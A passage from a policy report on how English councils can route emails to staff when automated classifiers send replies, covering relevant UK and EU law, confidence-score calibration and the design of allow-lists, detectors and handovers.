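Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and those that provide services must plan for common needs before anyone asks. Suppose a blind resident writes that the online form does not work with her screen reader, and the system sends her a link to the same form. The reply matches the subject of her email but directs her back to the form she cannot use. The housing code also requires landlords to record the disabilities that residents disclose and the adjustments they agree, which they cannot do if nobody notices the disclosure.

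Under the second duty, public bodies must have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A council could face a similar challenge if it never checked whether its classifier missed more messages from people who write in imperfect English.

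### When the law requires a person to decide

All these duties apply whether the council uses people or software. Separate rules restrict decisions made without human involvement, but many automatic replies fall outside those rules.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the UK rules, which now cover significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. It is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. The body must tell people about such decisions, let them put their case and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they want it.

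The changes took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they replaced a general prohibition, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system based on safeguards. A body still cannot take a significant decision solely by automated means if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health information, unless the person explicitly consents or there is a reason of substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. Messages from vulnerable people often contain health information, so councils have the least freedom to automate significant decisions about this group.

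Whether these rules cover an automatic reply depends largely on what counts as a decision, which the legislation does not define. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) interprets the term broadly, as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. The draft excludes merely applying a rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards.

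Telling a resident that her bin day is Tuesday is not a significant decision under this test. Refusing someone a service because of what they wrote probably is, since the draft lists refusing access to a public service or benefit among decisions with legal effects. A reply that refuses nothing but sends the person away, such as the one that gave the evicted family instructions for opening a council tax account, falls between the two.

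Staff had fixed the rule that messages about moving home get a certain template, but the software chose the label by analysing what the tenant wrote. That label determined whether anybody would consider the family's need for housing. This weakens any argument by the council that it decided nothing about the family because the software only applied a rule set by staff. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats a hospital system as automated decision-making if it sorts patients into urgency categories and triages them without meaningful human involvement. Most messages to a council inbox concern small matters, so the comparison with a hospital fits them less well, but it is reasonable for the few that concern housing or safety.

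The regulator has not settled the point. It was still consulting on the text in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and its guidance was not final in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and the law firm expects that courts will have to take it into account, which would give it more force than ordinary guidance.

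Under the ICO's draft, spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement, because some decisions are never checked. A body should also apply the safeguards to everybody unless it can accurately identify the people its decisions significantly affect. A classifier that misses 30 sensitive messages a month cannot identify them accurately. The simplest precaution is to say in every automatic reply that software sent it, and to give an easy way to reach a person. This will not protect everyone, since the ICO warns that people at risk may be less able to understand or challenge a decision.

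The EU has kept the stricter default that the UK abandoned. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a law that authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a classifier's label might count if everything that happens to a message depends on it, though the case was about loans, not correspondence. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

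In France, a public body may take some individual decisions by algorithm alone, but if the person affected lodges an administrative appeal, which asks the body to reconsider, it cannot decide the appeal that way. The Constitutional Council approved the law allowing this in decision 2018-765 DC. The body must also disclose its use of the algorithm, explain the main features on request and avoid sensitive data. The Council ruled out relying solely on systems that can revise their own rules without the body's control and approval.

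This comes close to requiring that a human handle every appeal, but it works only if the authority recognises the message as an appeal. In France, two months of silence on an administrative appeal generally counts as rejection. If software files an appeal as a routine enquiry and nobody reads it, the appeal can fail without staff or software having considered it.

German taxpayers can have an official consider a return that would otherwise be assessed entirely by computer. The country's Fiscal Code allows fully automated assessment when nothing calls for an official to handle the return (section 155). Any return that could be processed this way must have a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should consider (section 150). An entry in that field is a reason for an official to handle the case, to the extent that the entry concerns it (section 155). Where software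 selects risky returns, officials must examine those returns and a sufficient number chosen at random, and they must be able to pick out others themselves (section 88).

The German field works without software that understands what the taxpayer wrote. A council could copy it by adding a box to its missed-bin form that asks, "Is there anything a member of staff should know?", and sending every form with an entry to staff. If residents submitted 3,000 forms a month and one in ten used the box, staff would have 300 entries to read. At three minutes each, that would take 15 hours a month, including time spent on entries that need no action, such as "thanks". The box would not help people who email, or those who do not realise that their situation matters. German law requires the field only for tax returns, so for an English council it would be good practice rather than a legal requirement.

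English law requires the council to answer information requests, investigate suspected abuse and house some homeless families, and it attaches safeguards to significant automated decisions. It does not generally require a person to read every complaint, legal query or message about a vulnerable person before any reply goes out. The council should still adopt that rule, because it cannot perform these duties reliably if its software is allowed to close a case before anyone reads it. An automatic receipt is harmless if it gives an emergency contact and promises only that a member of staff will read the message.

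### Duties, deadlines and teams

The deadlines below are the usual ones in England. Team names vary between councils.

| Category | Typical wording | What the council owes | Deadline | Receiving team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a council service | "This is the third time I've reported it" | Log, investigate and answer, under a code that is guidance | 5 working days to acknowledge, then 10 to answer | Complaints |
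| Complaint from a council tenant | "Still no heating, and nobody rings back" | The same, under a statutory code | 5 working days to acknowledge, then 10 to answer | Housing complaints |
| Complaint about adult social care | "Mum's carer left early again" | Follow the statutory procedure | 3 working days to acknowledge | Social care complaints |
| Freedom of information request | "Why did you approve this licence?" | Confirm whether it holds the information and provide it, unless an exemption applies | 20 working days | Information governance |
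| Request for one's own data | "Send me everything you have about me" | Search for the data and provide a copy, unless an exemption applies | 1 month, or up to 3 if complex | Information governance |
| Letter before legal action | "Put this right or I'll go to court" | Reply under the relevant protocol and keep any complaint open | Usually 14 days for judicial review, 20 working days for housing conditions | Legal, with the service concerned |
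| Homelessness review | "You were wrong to turn us down" | Review the decision | 21 days for the sender to ask, then usually 8 weeks for the council | Homelessness reviews |
| Formal parking challenge | "The sign was hidden by a tree" | Consider the reasons and give a decision | 56 days | Parking appeals |
| Adult at risk | "She isn't eating or opening her post" | Make safeguarding enquiries if the legal conditions apply | No fixed number of days; reading it the same day is good practice | Adult safeguarding |
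| Child at risk | "The little ones are always crying" | Assess the concern and make enquiries if the legal test is met | 1 working day to decide the next steps | Children's social care |
| Homeless person or family | "Owner put us out friday" | Assess the application and provide temporary housing if the conditions apply | Temporary housing as soon as the duty arises | Housing options |
| Disabled person who needs an adjustment | "My screen reader can't open the form" | Make reasonable adjustments | No fixed number of days | The service concerned, with accessibility support |

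## Why a high confidence score does not exempt a sensitive case

Sending every sensitive case to staff takes up their time, so a supplier may suggest an exception for messages the classifier labels with high confidence. For example, if the classifier labels a message "complaint about a late repair" with 99% confidence, and staff have already written a good template about late repairs, the system could send the template and leave only the doubtful cases to staff.

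This suggestion treats the confidence score as a measure of how safe the reply is. The four arguments against it concern the consequences of a mistake, the reliability of the score, what the score measures, and what a public body owes to somebody who complains.

### The cost of a harmful reply

Let p be the probability that an automatic reply harms the sender, C the average cost of that harm, and h the cost of having staff handle the message. An automatic reply has an expected cost of p × C, so it is worth sending only if

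p × C < h, which means p < h / C

Suppose staff handling costs £6 a message (15 minutes at £24 an hour) and a harmful reply costs £6,000 on average, because some people miss an appeal or lose a tenancy. The highest acceptable risk of a harmful reply is then 6 / 6,000, or 0.1%. If the system answered the council's 600 sensitive messages a month and harmed one sender in 100, it would save £3,600 in staff time and cause £36,000 of harm each month.

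A score of 99% is therefore too low even if it is accurate. If only one wrong label in five did harm, a 99% score would still mean a 0.2% chance of harm, which is twice the limit. The same formula makes automatic replies easier to justify for routine messages. If a wrong answer about a bin day costs £20, for a second email and an extra collection, the limit is 30%.

It is hard to show that p is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident of this, the council would need to check about 3,000 replies and find none harmful, because if the true rate were exactly 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of finding none. The council takes five months to receive that many sensitive messages, and more than three years to receive that many from or about vulnerable people.

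The weakest part of the calculation is C, because a few very serious cases can dominate the average. If 99 out of 100 harmful replies cost £100 each and the other costs £600,000 because somebody is badly injured, the average is about £6,100. A manager who looked at a handful of typical mistakes would put C at £100 and the limit at 6%, which is about sixty times too high.

### Whether the score is reliable

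Even a generous limit is useless if the score does not match how often the label is right. To measure calibration, staff check a sample of labels, group them by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share of labels that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Researchers normally give larger groups more weight. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 messages:

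| Messages | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 100 | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

The weighted average gap is 6 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.06.

Since 97% of the council's messages are not sensitive, a system that called every message routine with a confidence score of 97% would have a calibration error of zero but miss every sensitive message. The council therefore has to measure calibration on sensitive messages separately.

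In the early 2000s, simple neural networks usually gave reliable probabilities when choosing between two labels, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025). In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were poorly calibrated, and that calibration got worse as the networks made fewer mistakes.

Ibrahim and Zaki (September 2026) report the most relevant recent results in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They gave 19 large language models 18 classification tasks, such as recognising politeness, hate speech or a writer's stance, and asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. The table gives results for some of the models on the median task of the 15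 used in the main comparisons.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Share of items scored 90% or more | Share of those items labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

At a threshold of 90%, Luna and Fable have quite different error rates. If a council's supplier replaced one model with another and kept the threshold, the council's error rate could multiply without any warning on the dashboard. Even Fable mislabelled about 5% of the items above the threshold, roughly fifty times the council's limit of 0.1%, though not every wrong label would cause harm.

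These were hard tasks on which trained people often disagree, and a model would probably do better on emails about bins, so the error rates do not transfer to a council inbox. The variation between tasks matters more. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave 78% of the items a score of at least 90% and was right about only 38% of those. It was right about 37% of the items overall, so its high scores carried almost no information. Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev's scores would be less reliable on Indian English dialect than on similar tasks, but the scores were more reliable, with an error of 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models compared on that task. The researchers recommend checking a small labelled sample for each kind of judgement before trusting any threshold.

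Studies of other tasks also found wide differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The models' averages ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of this excess to a small set of components inside the models, and suggests that training after the initial stage may make it worse.

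Poor calibration can be partly corrected. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, studied models that learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt. More examples generally improved accuracy, but calibration changed erratically. The researchers then trained a small additional model to correct the scores, based on which of those examples the main model got right or wrong. This cut the calibration error of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%, even though neither Gemini nor the test tasks had been used to train the small model. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a different method, in which people check selected labels. Its guarantees on errors hold even when the scores are badly calibrated, but they depend on people continuing to check.

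Errors on unfamiliar messages are harder to fix because testing the classifier on last year's emails would not reveal them. Suppose the council evacuates a tower block over a fire risk, and a resident writes, "When can we go back in for the cat?" The classifier has no label for evacuations, so it has to choose another, and it gives "pets in council housing" a confidence score of 93%.

### What the score measures

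Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, 99% for "complaint about a late repair" means only that the message has a 99% chance of being such a complaint, not that a template can settle it.

Three tenants complain about late repairs, and the classifier correctly labels each message as a complaint with 99% confidence. The first tenant wants a new date, the second has already had four dates and wants compensation, and the third mentions that the ceiling has started to sag over her baby's cot. A template with an apology and a rebooking link could settle only the first complaint. If anything, a high score for a sensitive category is a reason to involve staff, because it leaves less doubt that the complaints code applies.

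*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) lists three things to consider when judging whether such a rule treats someone fairly: how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. A confidence score covers only part of the second, the uncertainty about the label.

A council could train a classifier to predict whether a template will settle a message. The council would need past messages with a reliable record of whether the reply worked. A closed case does not show whether it did, so staff could phone a sample of senders to find out. Even then, the message would often lack the information needed to make the prediction. The repairs log shows whether the contractor came, and the tenant's file may show that she has a newborn baby. Software with access to those records could do better, but it would be a different system and would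 need its own tests.

Some decisions have no suitable outcome to predict, and some involve moral judgement. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, broadly favours letting machines decide but would exclude decisions of either kind. Deciding whether an apology is enough after four missed appointments arguably falls into both categories.

### What a complainant is owed

The right words are not enough in a reply to a complaint, because the reply reports what somebody has found out, decided or done. The software might send exactly what a good complaints officer would have written: "We are sorry that your mother's carer left early. We have spoken to the agency." If nobody has spoken to the agency, the second sentence is false.

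The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman expects the person who responds to clarify anything unclear with the complainant and give them a fair chance to set out their position. The Housing Ombudsman requires a landlord's complaints officer to have "the authority and autonomy to act". These provisions make sense only if the outcome is still open when the complaint arrives. If a template reply closes the case within a minute, nobody with the power to arrange a refund or a new care assessment has considered doing so.

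This argument holds however low the error rate is, because a complainant who would have received the same answer from staff has still lost the chance to persuade somebody. Many people would give up that chance for a quick answer, though, and some of the preference for human decisions may be just a dislike of machines. The argument also applies mainly to complaints and appeals, since somebody who asks for a copy of a published report probably does not mind who sends it.

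Sending a case to a member of staff does not guarantee that it will be considered, either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises governments' reliance on human oversight as a safeguard. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An officer who cannot change the outcome, or who approves whatever the software has drafted, gives the complainant little more than a template would. A rule that sensitive cases always go to staff therefore has to send them to someone with time to read them and the power to act on them.

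### The case for letting software answer

Staff can take a long time to reach a case. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about government departments and the NHS in England. In evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee for *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026), its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, forecast that about 3,400 cases would be waiting for a caseworker by the end of the year. The queue could reach about 5,500 the following year. An MP put the office's average time for assessing a complaint at 67 days. AI adds to the work, because a complainant whose case fails may use it to send a 20-page challenge half an hour later.

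The simple formula leaves out the cost of waiting. If the delay costs the sender £30, the total cost of staff handling is £36, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Staff also make harmful mistakes. Hilsenrath told the committee that the office had upheld 8% of the appeals it received in the past year, which she put at about 1% or less of all cases. These were errors in casework, not in sorting messages, and they include only cases where somebody appealed. Still, a fair comparison has to count them. If staff handling harms a share q of senders at the same average cost, the condition becomes

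p < q + h / C

If q is 1% and delay is ignored, the limit is 1.1%, eleven times the previous limit. This is the best reply to the cost argument, and a council that has never measured its own staff's errors cannot answer it. However, a supplier cannot use this reply without a figure for p.

Huq objects more broadly to a right to a human decision. He considers four grounds for it: overall accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned treatment, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right in general, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), a review of his article, summarises the aim as better machines rather than a return to human decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you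 wrong* adds that appeals to humans can increase errors. For example, if mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low marks and reviewers wrongly give in, the overall results become less accurate.

That is a good reason to be wary of a system that offers human review only to people who ask for it. It is a weaker objection to a rule that always sends sensitive cases to staff, because that rule also covers complaints from people who would never have appealed. Huq is also writing about decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict the result. His alternative requires good calibration, which the council would have to demonstrate on its own sensitive messages.

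Some sensitive messages need only a fact or a link. A man might ask for the deadline to appeal against a parking penalty, or a woman might write at 2 a.m. on a Sunday to ask for the phone number of a refuge. A rule that kept the number from her until Monday could put her in danger.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), approved on 4 February, allows automated decisions during triage, the initial sorting of complaints, but reserves later decisions for human caseworkers. It does not say that the office makes any automated decisions. If it does, the office accepts legal responsibility for them, and complainants have the right to ask for a human review of any decision that AI made alone.

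How much a promise of human decisions after triage protects complainants depends on what triage decides. The PHSO already scores cases out of ten for their public value and does not investigate those at or below a threshold. As demand grew, it raised the threshold from two to three in November 2025, and in February 2026 it considered raising it to four. Hilsenrath's example of a case that scored four was a complaint from a man whose mother was discharged from hospital with a kidney tumour, developed cancer without proper monitoring, and died. Nobody at the hearing described this scoring as AI. But if software made such decisions, the promise would not help people whose complaints it had turned away unless they knew about their right to a review and used it.

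Other complaints bodies are stricter. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our AI principles* promises human involvement throughout its processes. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* of South Australia's energy and water ombudsman (EWOSA) rules out final decisions by AI and requires staff to approve any substantive letter that AI has written.

### Acknowledging and prioritising without answering

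A council can get much of the speed of automatic replies without letting software answer sensitive cases. The system acknowledges the message, gives any emergency number that might help, and queues the case by urgency for staff, who write the answer. A woman who needs a refuge, for example, gets the number at once, and her case stays open.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly uses AI to write short summaries that help staff allocate complaints and find the most urgent ones, according to the copy of its *AI Transparency Statement* published by ANU Cybernetics. This is compatible with the two English complaints codes, under which organisations should consider early how complex a complaint is and whether the person is vulnerable or at risk.

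Mistakes also cost less. If the system puts a complaint too low in the queue, the sender waits longer, but somebody still reads it. If that delay costs £60 on average, compared with £6,000 for a harmful reply, the acceptable error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, which an ordinary classifier can achieve.

Software could acknowledge and log a first-stage complaint about a council service, which is all the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman asks of the council on receipt. At the second stage, the acknowledgement should also summarise the outstanding issues and what the person wants, which the housing code requires from the first stage. Software could draft this summary, but a member of staff should check it, because the rest of the investigation depends on it.

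The arrangement fails if staff never reach the bottom of the queue. Suppose 600 sensitive messages arrive each month and staff can answer 500. After six months, 600 people are waiting, most of whom have in effect been denied an answer because their messages got low scores. The council therefore needs a maximum wait, after which a message goes to the front whatever its score, and enough staff to keep to it. With those two conditions, the arrangement works better for sensitive cases than automatic answers or an unsorted queue.

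### If classifiers became far more accurate

A more accurate classifier would weaken the cost argument, because p would fall, but the council would still need thousands of checked messages to show that it had fallen far enough. Better software could also lower the limit on p. If drafting tools cut the cost of staff handling from £6 to £1, the simple formula would allow a harmful reply in only about one case in 6,000.

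Very high accuracy would also weaken the calibration argument, because it leaves little room for overconfidence. The effect is less direct, since the most accurate model in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues was not the best calibrated. If a classifier is right 999 times in 1,000, its average confidence score can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But with 20,000 messages a month, it would still make 20 mistakes, and all of them could be among the 80 messages from or about vulnerable people.

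The objection about what the score measures would still hold if the labels were more accurate, because a correct label does not show whether a template will settle the matter. Only a system that could check the relevant records, and had passed tests on what happened to people afterwards, would overcome it.

The argument that a complainant is owed consideration by somebody who can change the outcome does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. People may come to accept that a reliable machine with the power to grant a remedy is enough. Huq's position tends to support that view, but the ombudsmen's codes currently favour consideration by a person. Testing a classifier cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what public bodies owe people.

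The case for the always-human rule is therefore strongest for complaints and appeals and weakest for simple information requests. A council with good evidence could eventually let software answer requests for documents the council has already published. Messages from or about vulnerable people should be among the last that software may answer, because the harm is greatest there and the messages often leave out important facts.

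## Designing the routing and the handover to staff

A rule that sensitive messages always go to staff protects only the cases the classifier recognises. With a recall of 95%, the council's classifier treats 30 sensitive messages a month as routine, so the rule never applies to them.

The council therefore has to find more of the sensitive messages and limit the harm caused by missing the rest. It can do both by requiring a message to pass a series of checks before the system may reply on its own. Any check can send a message to staff, and no later check can reverse that. The system should still run the remaining checks, because staff need to know if a complaint is also a threat of legal action.

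### An allow-list instead of a list of exclusions

If a council lists the categories that software must not answer, such as complaints, and automates the rest, it has to think of every exception in advance. It would probably not think to list evacuations, for example, so an evacuated tenant who asked when she could go back in for her cat could be sent the policy on pets.

An allow-list names the few routine categories in which the council permits autonomous replies, and everything else goes to staff. The classifier also needs a "none of these" label, or it may put an unfamiliar message into a permitted category.

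The allow-list reduces harm even if the classifier does not improve. Suppose it covers 40% of the 18,460 messages that the classifier treats as routine, and the 30 missed cases divide in the same proportion. Twelve then get an automatic reply, and the other 18 reach staff as ordinary enquiries. However, automatic replies cover only 37% of all messages, down from 92%.

The missed cases will divide less evenly if the list includes subjects where sensitive messages are more common. "Missed bin" attracts repeat complaints, and "change of address" includes people who have fled their homes. For each category, the council should ask what an automatic reply could do if the sender were in trouble. Sending a collection date would do little harm, but a letter confirming a new address could put someone in danger.

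The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO) limits its website chatbot in a similar way. The chatbot answers questions about the Ombudsman's role and how to complain, while staff make every decision about a complaint, according to LGSCO's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* (January 2026). The chatbot uses only the Ombudsman's website and documents that staff have added, according to LGSCO's July 2026 transparency record. If it finds no answer there, it replies "I don't know". Staff monitor it daily and check its unanswered questions every week. The record describes tests of the "I don't know" reply but gives no error rate.

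The chatbot may also tell people whether the Ombudsman can investigate their complaint. They can complain whatever it answers, and a person will review the complaint, but someone wrongly told "no" may not bother. The Ombudsman counts fewer premature complaints and fewer calls as signs of success, but both numbers would also fall if people with good cases gave up.

### Fixed rules for words, senders and attachments

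Fixed rules send a message to staff regardless of the classifier's output. Trigger words might include "solicitor", "ombudsman", "evicted" and "suicide", with their common misspellings. The rules might also cover messages from courts, hospitals, the police, law firms and advice charities, which rarely write about routine matters. Messages with attachments that the software cannot read should go to staff too, since a photo could show an overflowing bin or an eviction notice.

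A fixed rule gives the same result every day and still works after a supplier changes the model, although a large language model would recognise many of these messages without one.

Word lists have gaps. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI system that answers non-emergency calls passes callers to a dispatcher if they use words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". Early on, it told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online when an officer should have gone to the scene, according to Taylor in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*. People can describe a crash without using any of those three words.

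### A detector for each kind of sensitive case

A detector is a classifier that answers one yes-or-no question. The council needs at least three:

- Is the sender unhappy with something the council or its contractors did or failed to do?
- Does the message ask for information under a legal right, challenge a decision or mention legal action?
- Does it give reason to think that somebody may come to harm, or cannot use a service safely without help?

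Each detector produces its own score, so a strong match with "change of address" no longer lowers the score for danger. Each detector can also have its own threshold, so the council might accept many false alarms when looking for people at risk, but fewer when looking for information requests.

It can also run two detectors for the same kind of case and send the message to staff if either one flags it. Suppose the first has a recall of 90% and the second 80%. Out of 600 sensitive messages, the first misses 60. If the second detector's misses are independent of the first's, it misses a fifth of those 60, which leaves 12:

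combined recall = 1 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 98%

If the second detector finds only messages that the first has already found, combined recall stays at 90% and the council still misses 60.

Real detectors usually fall between these two results, because a message that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Suppose 540 of the 600 messages are clear and 60 are vague. The first detector finds 95% of the clear ones and 45% of the vague ones, and the second finds 85% and 35%. Their overall recalls are still 90% and 80%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss about 4 clear messages and 21 vague ones, or about 25 in total, which is twice as many as the simple formula gives.

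A second detector helps most when it works differently from the first. One might be a small statistical model trained on the council's own emails, and the other a large language model that reads the whole thread. Two detectors that prompt the same language model are likely to miss the same cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services check their AI, tested several configurations from one model family and cautions that agreement among them is not independent evidence.

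### Checks that look beyond the main request

Some of the evidence is in the council's records, so the system should check them for earlier reports of the same problem, open complaints or legal cases, safeguarding concerns and agreed adjustments for a disability. The software that sorts the inbox needs only a yes or no, so a flag from social care can send a message to staff without showing the waste team why.

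The system should use records only to add protection, because a missing flag does not prove that somebody is safe, as the lapsed vulnerability indicators in Robodebt showed. If it cannot match the sender to a record, it should send only replies that would be right for anybody, such as the collection date for a given street.

The next check is for messages with more than one purpose. The system lists every request in the message and every statement about somebody's circumstances. If the standard reply doesn't deal with all of them, the message goes to staff. The message from the woman who wanted to change her address would go to staff because the standard reply wouldn't deal with "he doesn't know where we are".

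The council could send any message over 250 words to staff, since a question about a bin day is rarely that long. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes AI-written complaints to UK public bodies that are repetitive and full of unrelated comments, including one of about 200 pages. Thomas reports that a Newport councillor told colleagues that the main point gets lost in some of the AI-generated emails he receives.

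### Letting the sender ask for a person

Senders know things about their situation that no check can find. Every automatic reply should state near the top that software wrote it, and let the sender reach a member of staff with one click and without giving a reason. On web forms, a free-text box like the one on German tax returns can also give senders a way to reach staff. Any answer to an automatic reply should go to staff too. Many will only say "thanks", but some may come from people who got the wrong reply, such as a man who asked about his mother and received instructions for setting up a direct debit.

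Phone and chat systems can ask people to confirm the label before routing them. The Home Office and police chiefs have developed software that redirects people who call 101, the police non-emergency number, about a problem that another body handles. According to the government announcement *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (August 2026), the software tells callers the reason it has identified for their call, and they must accept or reject it. If the reason is broad, the software asks extra safeguarding questions. Callers can ask for a handler at any time, and the call goes to the police if there is doubt.

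Fifteen forces piloted the software. The announcement calls the pilots successful but does not report how many callers the software wrongly sent elsewhere. LBC's *More police calls to be answered by AI chatbots* reports that Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE saw benefits in such technology but did not want to give the police a "blank cheque".

A council chat window could copy the confirmation step. If it asked the evicted tenant, "Do you want to register for council tax at a new address?", he could say no. But someone who is frightened or speaks little English may agree to a wrong label just to get to the next step. Confirmation and a contact button add to the detectors but cannot replace them.

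### When the checks disagree or fail

If the classifier labels a message "collection date" and the complaints detector flags it, the message goes to staff. The software should not average the two scores, because a very high score for a wrong label could then outweigh a correct warning.

Messages should also go to staff if a check fails to run, for example because the text is garbled or the supplier's server is down. If a detector crashes and the system records its score as zero, the message looks safe. The system should therefore reply only if every check has returned a valid result. If a fault lasts all day, nearly 700 messages will wait for staff. A manager might be tempted to switch off the broken check, so the council should decide in advance that the messages will wait.

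The table shows how the checks would handle some messages from earlier sections and one new one if collection dates and missed bins are on the allow-list, and moving home, changes of address and pets are not.

| Message | Classifier's label | What stops an automatic reply | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When is my bin day?" | Collection date | Nothing | Automatic reply |
| "You've missed my bin again" | Missed bin | Two earlier reports on record | Complaints |
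| "Please change my address … he doesn't know where we are" | Change of address | Allow-list, detector for people at risk, second purpose | Safeguarding |
| "Owner put us out friday" | Moving home | Allow-list | General queue, then housing options |
| "When can we go back in for the cat?" | Pets in council housing | Allow-list | General queue, then housing |
| "You didn't answer my question about Mum" | Council tax payment | It answers an automatic reply | General queue, then adult safeguarding |
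| "What day do the bins go? My wife always did them." | Collection date | Probably nothing | Automatic reply |

The allow-list keeps the evicted family from getting a wrong reply, but if no detector flags their message, it joins the general queue with no sign that it is urgent. Staff will read it, perhaps two days later. The system still needs the detectors to move such messages to the front of the queue.

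The writer of the last message may be a widower, or his wife may be away for the week. He gets the right day either way. If he now lives alone, he could lose out on a council tax discount that a member of staff might have mentioned, but a council can tolerate this kind of miss.

### What staff receive

In a handover, the system transfers a message to staff with what it knows about the message. The police chatbot Bobbi is a useful model for this. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched it in November 2025 to answer non-emergency questions. People cannot use it to report a crime, and it passes them to an operator if they ask for one or if it cannot answer, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025).

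If Bobbi detects signs that somebody may be at risk, it opens a case and flags it for staff with a yellow warning sign before offering the person a live chat. The operator who joins sees the full transcript, the risk indicators, a summary and suggested next steps, so the person does not have to repeat everything. This description comes from the software's supplier, Salesforce, in *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police*.

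Opening the case first matters because some people decline the chat, and staff would otherwise hear only about those who accept. Willing (2026) reports in *Thames Valley Police’s Bobbi AI Agent Powered by Salesforce Agentforce* that Rob Brind, a superintendent, said people writing about sexual offences or domestic abuse sometimes wanted to "test the water" before speaking to anybody.

A council can use the same approach for email. Suppose a tenant writes on Monday 2 March 2026: "Still no heating and the baby's chest is bad again. If it's not fixed by Friday I'm getting a solicitor." Staff should see something like this:

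| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Message | The full text, with the earlier thread and any attachments |
| Why it came to staff | Complaint: "still no heating". Person at risk: "the baby's chest is bad". Legal: "solicitor" |
| Earlier contacts | Heating fault reported by phone on 20 February; no repair recorded |
| Owner | Housing complaints |
| Others who must act | Repairs, today; legal team, to decide whether this is a letter of claim |
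| Deadlines | Acknowledge the complaint by 9 March; reply by 30 March if it is a letter of claim |
| What the tenant has been told | Automatic receipt at 10.14 a.m., with emergency numbers |

Staff see the original message first because a summary can leave out the most important sentence. One team owns the case because otherwise each team might assume that another has replied. The deadlines run from the day the message arrived and should not restart if somebody corrects the label or moves the case.

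The council may promise in the receipt only what it can be sure of doing. "A member of staff will read your message by 5 p.m. on Wednesday" is a good promise if the council has enough staff to keep it. "We are investigating your complaint" is false until somebody starts investigating. "You do not need to do anything else" could lead a sender to miss an appeal deadline.

It should also reveal nothing about the person's message. An email with the subject line "Your report of domestic abuse" could appear on a phone that the abuser checks. The council should use the same neutral wording for every case and send it only to the address the message came from. It should include emergency numbers in all automatic messages, including routine replies, because anyone whose sensitive message the detectors miss will get a routine reply.

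### When somebody is in danger at night

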